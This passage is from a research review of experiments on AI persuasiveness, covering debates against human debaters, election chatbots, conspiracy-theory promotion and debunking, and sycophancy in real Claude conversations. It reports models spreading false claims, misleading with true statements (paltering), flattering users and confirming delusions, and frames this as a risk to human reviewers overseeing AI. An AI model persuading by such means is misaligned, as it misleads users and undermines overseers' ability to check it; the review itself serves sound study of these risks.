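Slowing it down only required a delay before each message. The length was harder to control, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

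target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations that it has finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 57 halfway through the experiment, its target for the next day is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, to make up for its longer messages at the start.

Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the limited AI more human.

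The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts the same, also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of persuaders. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it got more information into the same conversation.

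This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison with humans. Participants who are being persuaded may keep talking, which gives the persuader time to make more claims, so the number of claims could partly be a result of successful persuasion. The limit also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A claim that can be fact-checked may still be false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

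If AI's lead over human persuaders does come mostly from writing more, developers could shrink it by limiting how fast a model writes to reviewers. But a limit of 51 words every minute and a half would remove much of the benefit of automating research.

### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm's team knew the charity well, having raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

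In the latest version of the analysis, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. In the earlier version, from June 2026, the ratio was about 2.7. The AI raised an estimated 17.2 pence more per participant than the control group, and the canvassers raised an estimated 6.4 pence more.

The researchers had instructed the AI to use a single strategy, explaining what each donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, including making them think about how they would regret not giving. The AI may have used all seven well, but people who have just been persuaded to give might rate their partner highly on everything, so these ratings are weak evidence about how the AI persuaded them.

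The experiment supports the claim that the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is an easy decision. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money. Canvassers also usually talk to people, but in this experiment they had to type.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the others. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. When participants in the donation study got another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. They hadn't planned this survey in advance, and participants had had only one conversation per issue. An adviser that talks to someone every day could renew the effect, but the experiments didn't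 test this.

Hackenburg and colleagues list further limits. All the conversations were in text, and a person's standing or warmth might count for more face to face. They doubt this would change much, because other researchers have found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. The persuaders were also strangers, and the AI might not have the same lead over someone the listener already trusts. The chat program may also have slowed the humans down. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep them from using AI, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied.

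The participants' attention may be the hardest condition to reproduce outside the experiment. They earned about £12 an hour to read and answer political arguments, and most people would stop much sooner without pay.

### Voters in three countries

In an election experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also found that conversations with AI change political opinions. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't establish whether AI is more persuasive than people, but it shows how much the effect depends on the subject.

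According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part in an experiment before the 2024 presidential election. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of the two. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations had three rounds of messages and took about six minutes. The chatbot knew whom the participant preferred and was instructed to be respectful and factual. Unlike participants in the British experiments, these participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them.

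Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points overall, and by more among people who had initially favored the opponent. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Published figures differ for the pro-Trump chatbot. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports a shift of 1.51 points among likely Harris voters, but Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

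The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. In both countries, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came from a test with about 500 people in Massachusetts, who discussed a local vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

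One plausible reason for these differences is that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris and had firmer opinions. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. But the experiments took place in different countries and at different points in the campaigns, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

The study also tested more directly whether information matters, by barring the chatbot from using facts and data in some conversations. The effect then fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, where about 2 of the 10 points would have remained. Because the researchers controlled whether the AI could cite facts, a participant's growing agreement can't explain the difference. Together with the British result, this makes it fairly likely that supplying facts, or what look like facts, causes much of the persuasion.

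About a third of the American effect remained a month later. If the same share held for Trump voters, roughly 1.3 points of their 3.9-point shift remained. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP (The Star, *Studies*, 2025) that about one in 25 Americans and one in 10 Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote. He added that saying how you will vote isn't the same as voting. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle says the American chatbots made people feel warmer about the opposing candidate but didn't change what they thought of their own.

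Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times as large as the effect of political advertisements in earlier American elections. That comparison is weak evidence of AI's skill, because participants were paid to spend several minutes with the chatbot and could reply to it. A human volunteer who talked to the same people for six minutes might also have had a larger effect than the advertisements.

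### Why earlier studies found no difference

Hackenburg and colleagues' result seems to conflict with earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined every study found by May 2025 that compared AI directly with human persuaders and met strict conditions on design and reporting. Seven of 112 papers qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

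The studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' g:

g = (average result for AI − average result for humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary, and g includes a small correction for studies with few participants. The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, AI would lead by half a point, with a range from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. A 4.6-point lead over elite debaters on the same scale would be a g of 0.18, well above the interval.

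Both results can be correct, because an average near zero can include some settings in which AI wins and others in which people do. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies. They looked for these differences in the model, the format and the topic. A count of the comparisons by model and format shows why this was difficult:

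| Models | Single written message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 comparisons, 6,969 people | None |
| GPT-4 | 2 comparisons, 734 people | 2 comparisons, 600 people |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None | 3 comparisons, 9,119 people |

The oldest models only wrote single messages, and the Claude models only held conversations. GPT-4 did both, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. A difference in results between two cells of the table could therefore be due to the model, the format or the topic.

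None of these factors made a statistically significant difference when Hölbling and colleagues tested it alone. When they combined all of them in one analysis, g was 0.49 higher for conversations than for single messages and 0.22 higher for health topics than for politics. The same analysis found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that, with only 12 results, the analysis may be fitting the peculiarities of individual studies.

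The model is still a plausible part of the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest in the meta-analysis, and Hackenburg and colleagues used several later ones. Adding up the terms in Hölbling and colleagues' calculation gives a g of about −0.02 for the Claude models in conversations about politics, a setting close to that of the British experiments. Conversation alone therefore doesn't seem to give AI a lead, though most of the evidence for this estimate comes from one study with 8,411 participants. The later models also had instructions that researchers had already found to work well, so part of the improvement may come from better prompting.

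The evidence on format comes mostly from outside the meta-analysis. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* describes a test with 4,955 people, in which GPT-4 and human persuasion experts each wrote messages on divisive American issues. GPT-4 did about as well as the experts, and better on some issues. Written messages remove most of the AI's speed advantage, because readers don't see how long they took to write. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a tie when they limited how much the AI wrote and how fast, which removed much of the same advantage.

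This suggests that a capable model is more persuasive than people when it can use its speed, and that this advantage shrinks or disappears when it can't. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments differ in model and country as well as format. None of them compared a 2026 model with human experts who had several days to write their best case, which would show more directly whether the newest models argue better as well as faster.

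There is less evidence on whether AI's advantage over people depends on the topic. The election study shows that AI can move people much further on some subjects than on others, but human persuaders might also do better on those subjects. To find where AI has the greatest advantage, researchers would need to test the same model, format and human persuaders on many kinds of question. The British experiments did not do this, because their ten questions were all about national policy.

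### In what sense this is superhuman persuasion

Hackenburg's Cambridge talk *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (2026) uses the phrase "superhuman persuasion" in its subtitle. The phrase is accurate in a narrow sense. In typed conversations of about 15 minutes with strangers who were paid to take part, models instructed to persuade moved average opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The models also raised more money for one charity, though the amounts were small.

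The AI had a larger effect on average than the human debaters in these experiments, but many participants who talked to a debater will have moved further than many who talked to the AI. "Superhuman" therefore means less here than it does in chess, where a superhuman program beats the world champion in almost every game. The AI and the debater never argued with each other, and no participant heard both on the same question within an experiment, so the results don't show which would win if a person listened to both before deciding, as the judge does in oversight by debate.

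It is also unclear whether the AI has found better arguments than people can. When researchers limited its speed and the length of its responses, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A reviewer facing a persuasive system today is probably reading arguments that a well-informed person could make, but with about three times as many claims to check.

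## What makes AI systems persuasive

An AI system's persuasiveness may come from its size, its training, its instructions, what it knows about the listener, or the amount of evidence it supplies. The main source matters for superalignment. If persuasiveness simply comes with general capability, every more capable system will be harder to supervise, but if it comes mostly from particular kinds of training, developers have some control over it.

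Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the largest attempt so far to separate these causes. *Science* published the work that December. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their views before and after talking to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each:

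| What changed | Persuasive effect, percentage points | Share of accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 | Higher for larger models, if later training was the same |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models learn to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not statistically significant) | +4.9 |
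| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal data about the listener | +0.4 | – |

For comparison, the average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

### Size and training

The effect of size follows a simple formula:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train the smaller and larger models on text. Training a model with ten times the computing power adds 1.59 points, and a hundred times adds about 3.2. Each further point therefore requires much more computing power than the last.

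The relationship between computing power and persuasiveness was clearest among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way. It disappeared among models that companies had finished training themselves, where ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of 0.32 points (uncertainty interval −1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3 was probably the largest model in the study, but it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o. The sizes of these commercial models are outside estimates, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

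The two versions of GPT-4o are the most informative comparison. Researchers think they are the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from what OpenAI did after the initial training. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed. The newer version came a month before the flattering one that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times more computing power to get the same gain from size alone, though given the uncertainty in the 1.59, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900.

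Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade on purpose, using two methods. In one, open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no significant difference. The other method had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind.
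2. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The GPT-4o version picked the one it expected to be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that reply.

Using a large proprietary model to choose its replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This slightly overstates the result. Fine-tuning the small model by imitation hardly helped, and someone with only a laptop couldn't have run the large model that chose the replies.

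Picking replies added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. They also think the method could do better, because it chose only among replies written with the same strategy.

The model that picks replies is much like the reward model in RLHF, except that it predicts whether a reply will change someone's mind instead of whether people will approve of it. RLHF can also reward convincing answers, which might explain why the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the training caused the difference.

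Persuasive power grew with general capability when training was held constant, but among the leading models of early 2025, differences in training mattered more. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer can choose not to train a model to win arguments but still has to train it, and the GPT-4o comparison suggests that ordinary training can make a model more persuasive.

### Instructions and the amount of information

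Every model in the study also received instructions on how to persuade, chosen at random from eight sets. The simplest instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, show that many people agreed, or appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simplest instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigns in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

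The most persuasive instructions also produced the most fact-checkable claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and 75% for commercial models.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training, instructions and personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI made about 22 claims in each, compared with the usual 5.6. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra 16.5 claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points.

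That calculation assumes that the claims themselves did the persuading. Telling a model to use evidence also changes the tone and length of its replies, and people may take a long, detailed answer as a sign of expertise without weighing its content. They may also give up trying to answer so many points. Jennifer Allen of New York University compares the technique to a "Gish gallop", in which a debater makes more claims than an opponent can rebut, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. In later tests, telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

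GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Part of this could again be the amount of information, because a conversation has room for more than 200 words. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

### Personal data

Tailoring arguments to each person, a commonly feared form of AI persuasion, had only a small effect when Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing it. In the simplest, the model saw the participant's first rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, either to train the model or to pick its replies. Personal data added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than 1 point.

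A smaller experiment seems to show a much larger effect. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had Americans debate GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each side had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to reply and three to conclude. In some debates, one side knew the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

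The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with it were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

But the 81.2% doesn't measure what the personal data added, because it compares an AI that had the data with humans who didn't. It therefore combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 at all. The 2024 working paper, which covers 820 of the participants, gives both figures. The odds were 81.7% higher than with a human when GPT-4 had the data and 21.3% higher when it didn't:

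effect of the data = 1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.5

So the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. This estimate is very uncertain because each condition had only about 150 debates. Even the 81.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, and GPT-4's lead without the data could have been chance.

The format may explain some of the remaining difference. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote its opening before reading anything from the participant, so knowing that she was, say, a retired Democrat could help it choose a first argument. In the British conversations, which averaged seven turns, even models without people's data could adapt to what they were told, so the data had less to add. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also used different scales, so 50% higher odds and 0.43 points are not directly comparable.

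Earlier research was mixed too. Salvi and colleagues cite one study that found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 demographic and political data, one that found a clear benefit from matching messages to people's psychology, and one that found tailored political ads worked slightly better. Because the British study is much larger, a small effect is the better estimate of how much more persuasive an AI system becomes when it is given a few facts about someone before a single conversation. None of these experiments tested a system that someone had confided in for months, which would have far more information about that person.

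Tailored arguments may also be hard to recognise. Salvi told PsyPost, in *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, that his team found no trace of the personal data in the style of GPT-4's arguments. With or without the data, GPT-4 wrote more formally and logically than the human debaters, who relied more on emotion and personal stories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

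*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could use evidence to change the minds of 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories. Each person described a theory in their own words and gave the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Some influential accounts of conspiracy belief suggest that facts should make little difference, because people hold these beliefs to satisfy psychological needs.

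The researchers describe how this worked in an article for MIT Technology Review, published in Slovenian as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*. People who think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, but adds that it burns hot enough to cut the steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower. Few people arguing with a relative would know that. After about eight minutes of conversation, roughly a quarter of participants said they no longer believed the theory.

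*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public data. The researchers reported both problems and sent the journal a corrected analysis. They say the corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size. *Science* was still checking this when it published the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments. The main finding will therefore probably hold, even if the exact numbers change.

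These conversations seem to work because the AI presents evidence. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted in most of them. According to Huxiu, the effect almost vanished when Costello's team barred the AI from using evidence and had it argue instead that such beliefs hurt other people.

AI can be persuasive without years of published rebuttals to draw on. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes tests in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Even investigators knew little at the time, but the chatbot could still reduce belief in conspiracy theories about the two attacks, partly by questioning people's reasoning and admitting what nobody knew yet.

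### Talking people into them

These results would be encouraging if AI were persuasive only because the facts were on its side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated 91% of these theories as false. The AI then argued for the theory or against it, with these effects on belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

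| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

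GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, unless it was instructed to be accurate. Its safeguards made no noticeable difference. Participants also said that it made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it argued for the theory. They had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that agreed may also have been more pleasant to talk to.

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o does badly on the earlier test of whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, so an overseer couldn't infer much from the fact that it changed her mind. Very large changes were somewhat more informative. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If the AI is equally likely to argue either side, a shift that large comes from the argument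 against the theory about 70% of the time.

The damage was reversible. After the conversation, researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The conditions for correction were ideal because it came immediately, from someone who knew what the AI had been told to do. An overseer may have nobody to tell her which claims were false.

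People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. When Claude, Grok or Gemini had argued for a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it rose by less than 9 percentage points. Across all the models in that experiment, arguing against a theory cut this proportion by 24 points. The posts were only an exercise, but the result suggests that people can come to believe something without being ready to support it publicly. That reluctance might give some protection when a reviewer has to sign an approval.

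The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2. When researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5.2 refused when the other three models mostly complied, but it does show that a model can be persuasive without arguing for whatever it is told to.

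### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

In the British study, the most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of the AI's claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share was 78% with most instructions but 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The 500 most persuasive conversations had nearly four times as many claims as usual, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These conversations therefore averaged between six and seven inaccurate claims each, instead of about one.

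The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The newer models in Costello and colleagues' experiments showed a similar pattern. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, but Claude increased belief in conspiracy theories by at least as much.

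A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones. If so, making a model more persuasive reduces its accuracy only when the persuasion depends on the number of facts. Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate also reduced its persuasive effect by about 60% when it promoted conspiracy theories, but made no significant difference when it refuted them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect.

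This is the most useful result here for anyone judging an AI's arguments, because it shows that requiring accuracy can make persuasion track the truth better. But GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking an AI's claims one at a time would miss this kind of argument.

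The rule worked partly because GPT-4o followed it and could roughly distinguish true claims from false ones. A misaligned system might not follow it, and an overseer who can't check the claims would have trouble noticing.

### Listeners who don't argue back

Some of AI's persuasive power may come from how people behave when they talk to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening, with a language model that always argued for the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

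The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. People often defend their view when another person disagrees, and think of objections in the process. They do this less with an AI, so more of its arguments go unanswered.

Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much this adds to AI's persuasiveness. It probably doesn't explain why AI did better than debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because nobody told those participants whether their partner was a person. If they had known, the AI's lead might have been larger, but knowing might also have made some of them more suspicious, especially about politics, where they have more at stake than in the timing of exercise.

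Some people are also easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues compared the change in belief when the AI argued for a claim with the change when it argued against it. The gap was about 39 points for the quarter of participants who were easiest to move and 17.5 for the hardest quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference, and people with more education were only slightly harder to move.

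The finding that frequent AI users were harder to persuade is a correlation, so using AI may not be what makes people resistant. It therefore offers only limited reassurance to a company whose reviewers would use AI every day. Those reviewers may also come to trust the system more, and greater trust was associated with being easier to persuade.

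## How AI affects beliefs and decisions in advice and everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an AI system to change people's minds. In everyday use, people usually come to a chatbot for help, and nobody has told it to persuade them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a friend was wrong to miss her birthday. The chatbot calls the friend selfish, the woman comes to believe this, and she ends the friendship. Each step can happen without the next, since she might ignore the chatbot's opinion, or believe it and stay friends.

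Most studies of everyday influence measure only one or two of these steps. They also rarely compare a chatbot's effect with a human adviser's, so they can't show whether users would have done better to ask a person.

### Real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, had also led the earlier research on why raters prefer sycophantic answers. The new study looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse able to run their own life:

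- **Reality distortion:** the user could come away with a false belief. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion or invents information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude. In severe cases, they do this systematically, for example by saying that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves decisions that depend on their own values to Claude. In severe cases, they do this in many areas of life.

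Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values or does afterwards. That potential isn't harmful in itself; a patient who hands a judgement over to a good doctor, for example, may be better off.

Claude models did the classification, so that nobody had to read private conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
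2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for each kind of distortion, as none, mild, moderate or severe.
3. Where it found moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

On a test set, Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

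Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. Opus found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. It found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement that week.

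If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative assumption, a rate of 0.076% comes to 76,000 conversations a day and 0.018% to 18,000. The true rates could be higher, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell it. They could also be lower. If Opus wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.02%, more than the 0.018% reported for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

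About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Claude distorted reality far more often by agreeing too strongly with what the user already thought than by making things up, which was rare. Some users believed relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated coincidences as confirmation. The users took each answer as further proof and came back with a more elaborate story. In conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and wrote complete messages for users to send.

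Some of these conversations had consequences outside the chat. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of events, and some ended relationships or sent angry messages because of these beliefs. Most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. In another group of about 50, users sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately because the words didn't feel like their own.

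Because it draws on transcripts, the study is good evidence of how Claude behaved, but it is much weaker evidence of how Claude affected users. Someone who already suspected a conspiracy might have ended the same relationship without talking to a chatbot. The study also did not compare Claude's advice with human advice, and a friend who hears one side of a quarrel may call the partner toxic too.

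Distortion was more common among users who showed signs of being vulnerable, being emotionally attached to Claude, relying on it to get through the day or treating it as an authority. Opus found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. The stronger the signs of these circumstances were, the more often potential distortion seemed to turn into a false belief or a regretted action. Attachment and deference to Claude's authority had the strongest associations.

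### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief still rated their conversations better than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs of a distorted value judgement or action, though this is partly because regret was one of the signs Opus checked for. The results suggest that a company can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but that ratings may falsely reassure it about harm that users don't notice.

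Training on such ratings could therefore reward distortion, just as it rewards sycophancy. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of these 32 times, then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer. Picking from more answers had little effect on how often the chosen answer was disempowering. So this preference model didn't favour disempowering answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

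Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it took several months and the people giving feedback may have changed. For example, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

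### Advice that takes the user's side

Controlled experiments can show whether an AI's agreement changes the people it agrees with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or breaking the law.

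In one test, Cheng, Lee and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They selected 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the poster. On average, the AI models told these posters that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Reddit's voters are an imperfect moral standard and probably reflect American norms, but a person who asked the forum would have learned that most readers disagreed with them.

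The version of the study published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. The preprint describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict that Reddit voters had blamed on the person telling the story. They imagined being that person and read an AI's answer, which either endorsed the person's actions or sided with the voters. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers had made the AI about as sycophantic as commercial models.

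Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Both scales ran from 1 to 7:

| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
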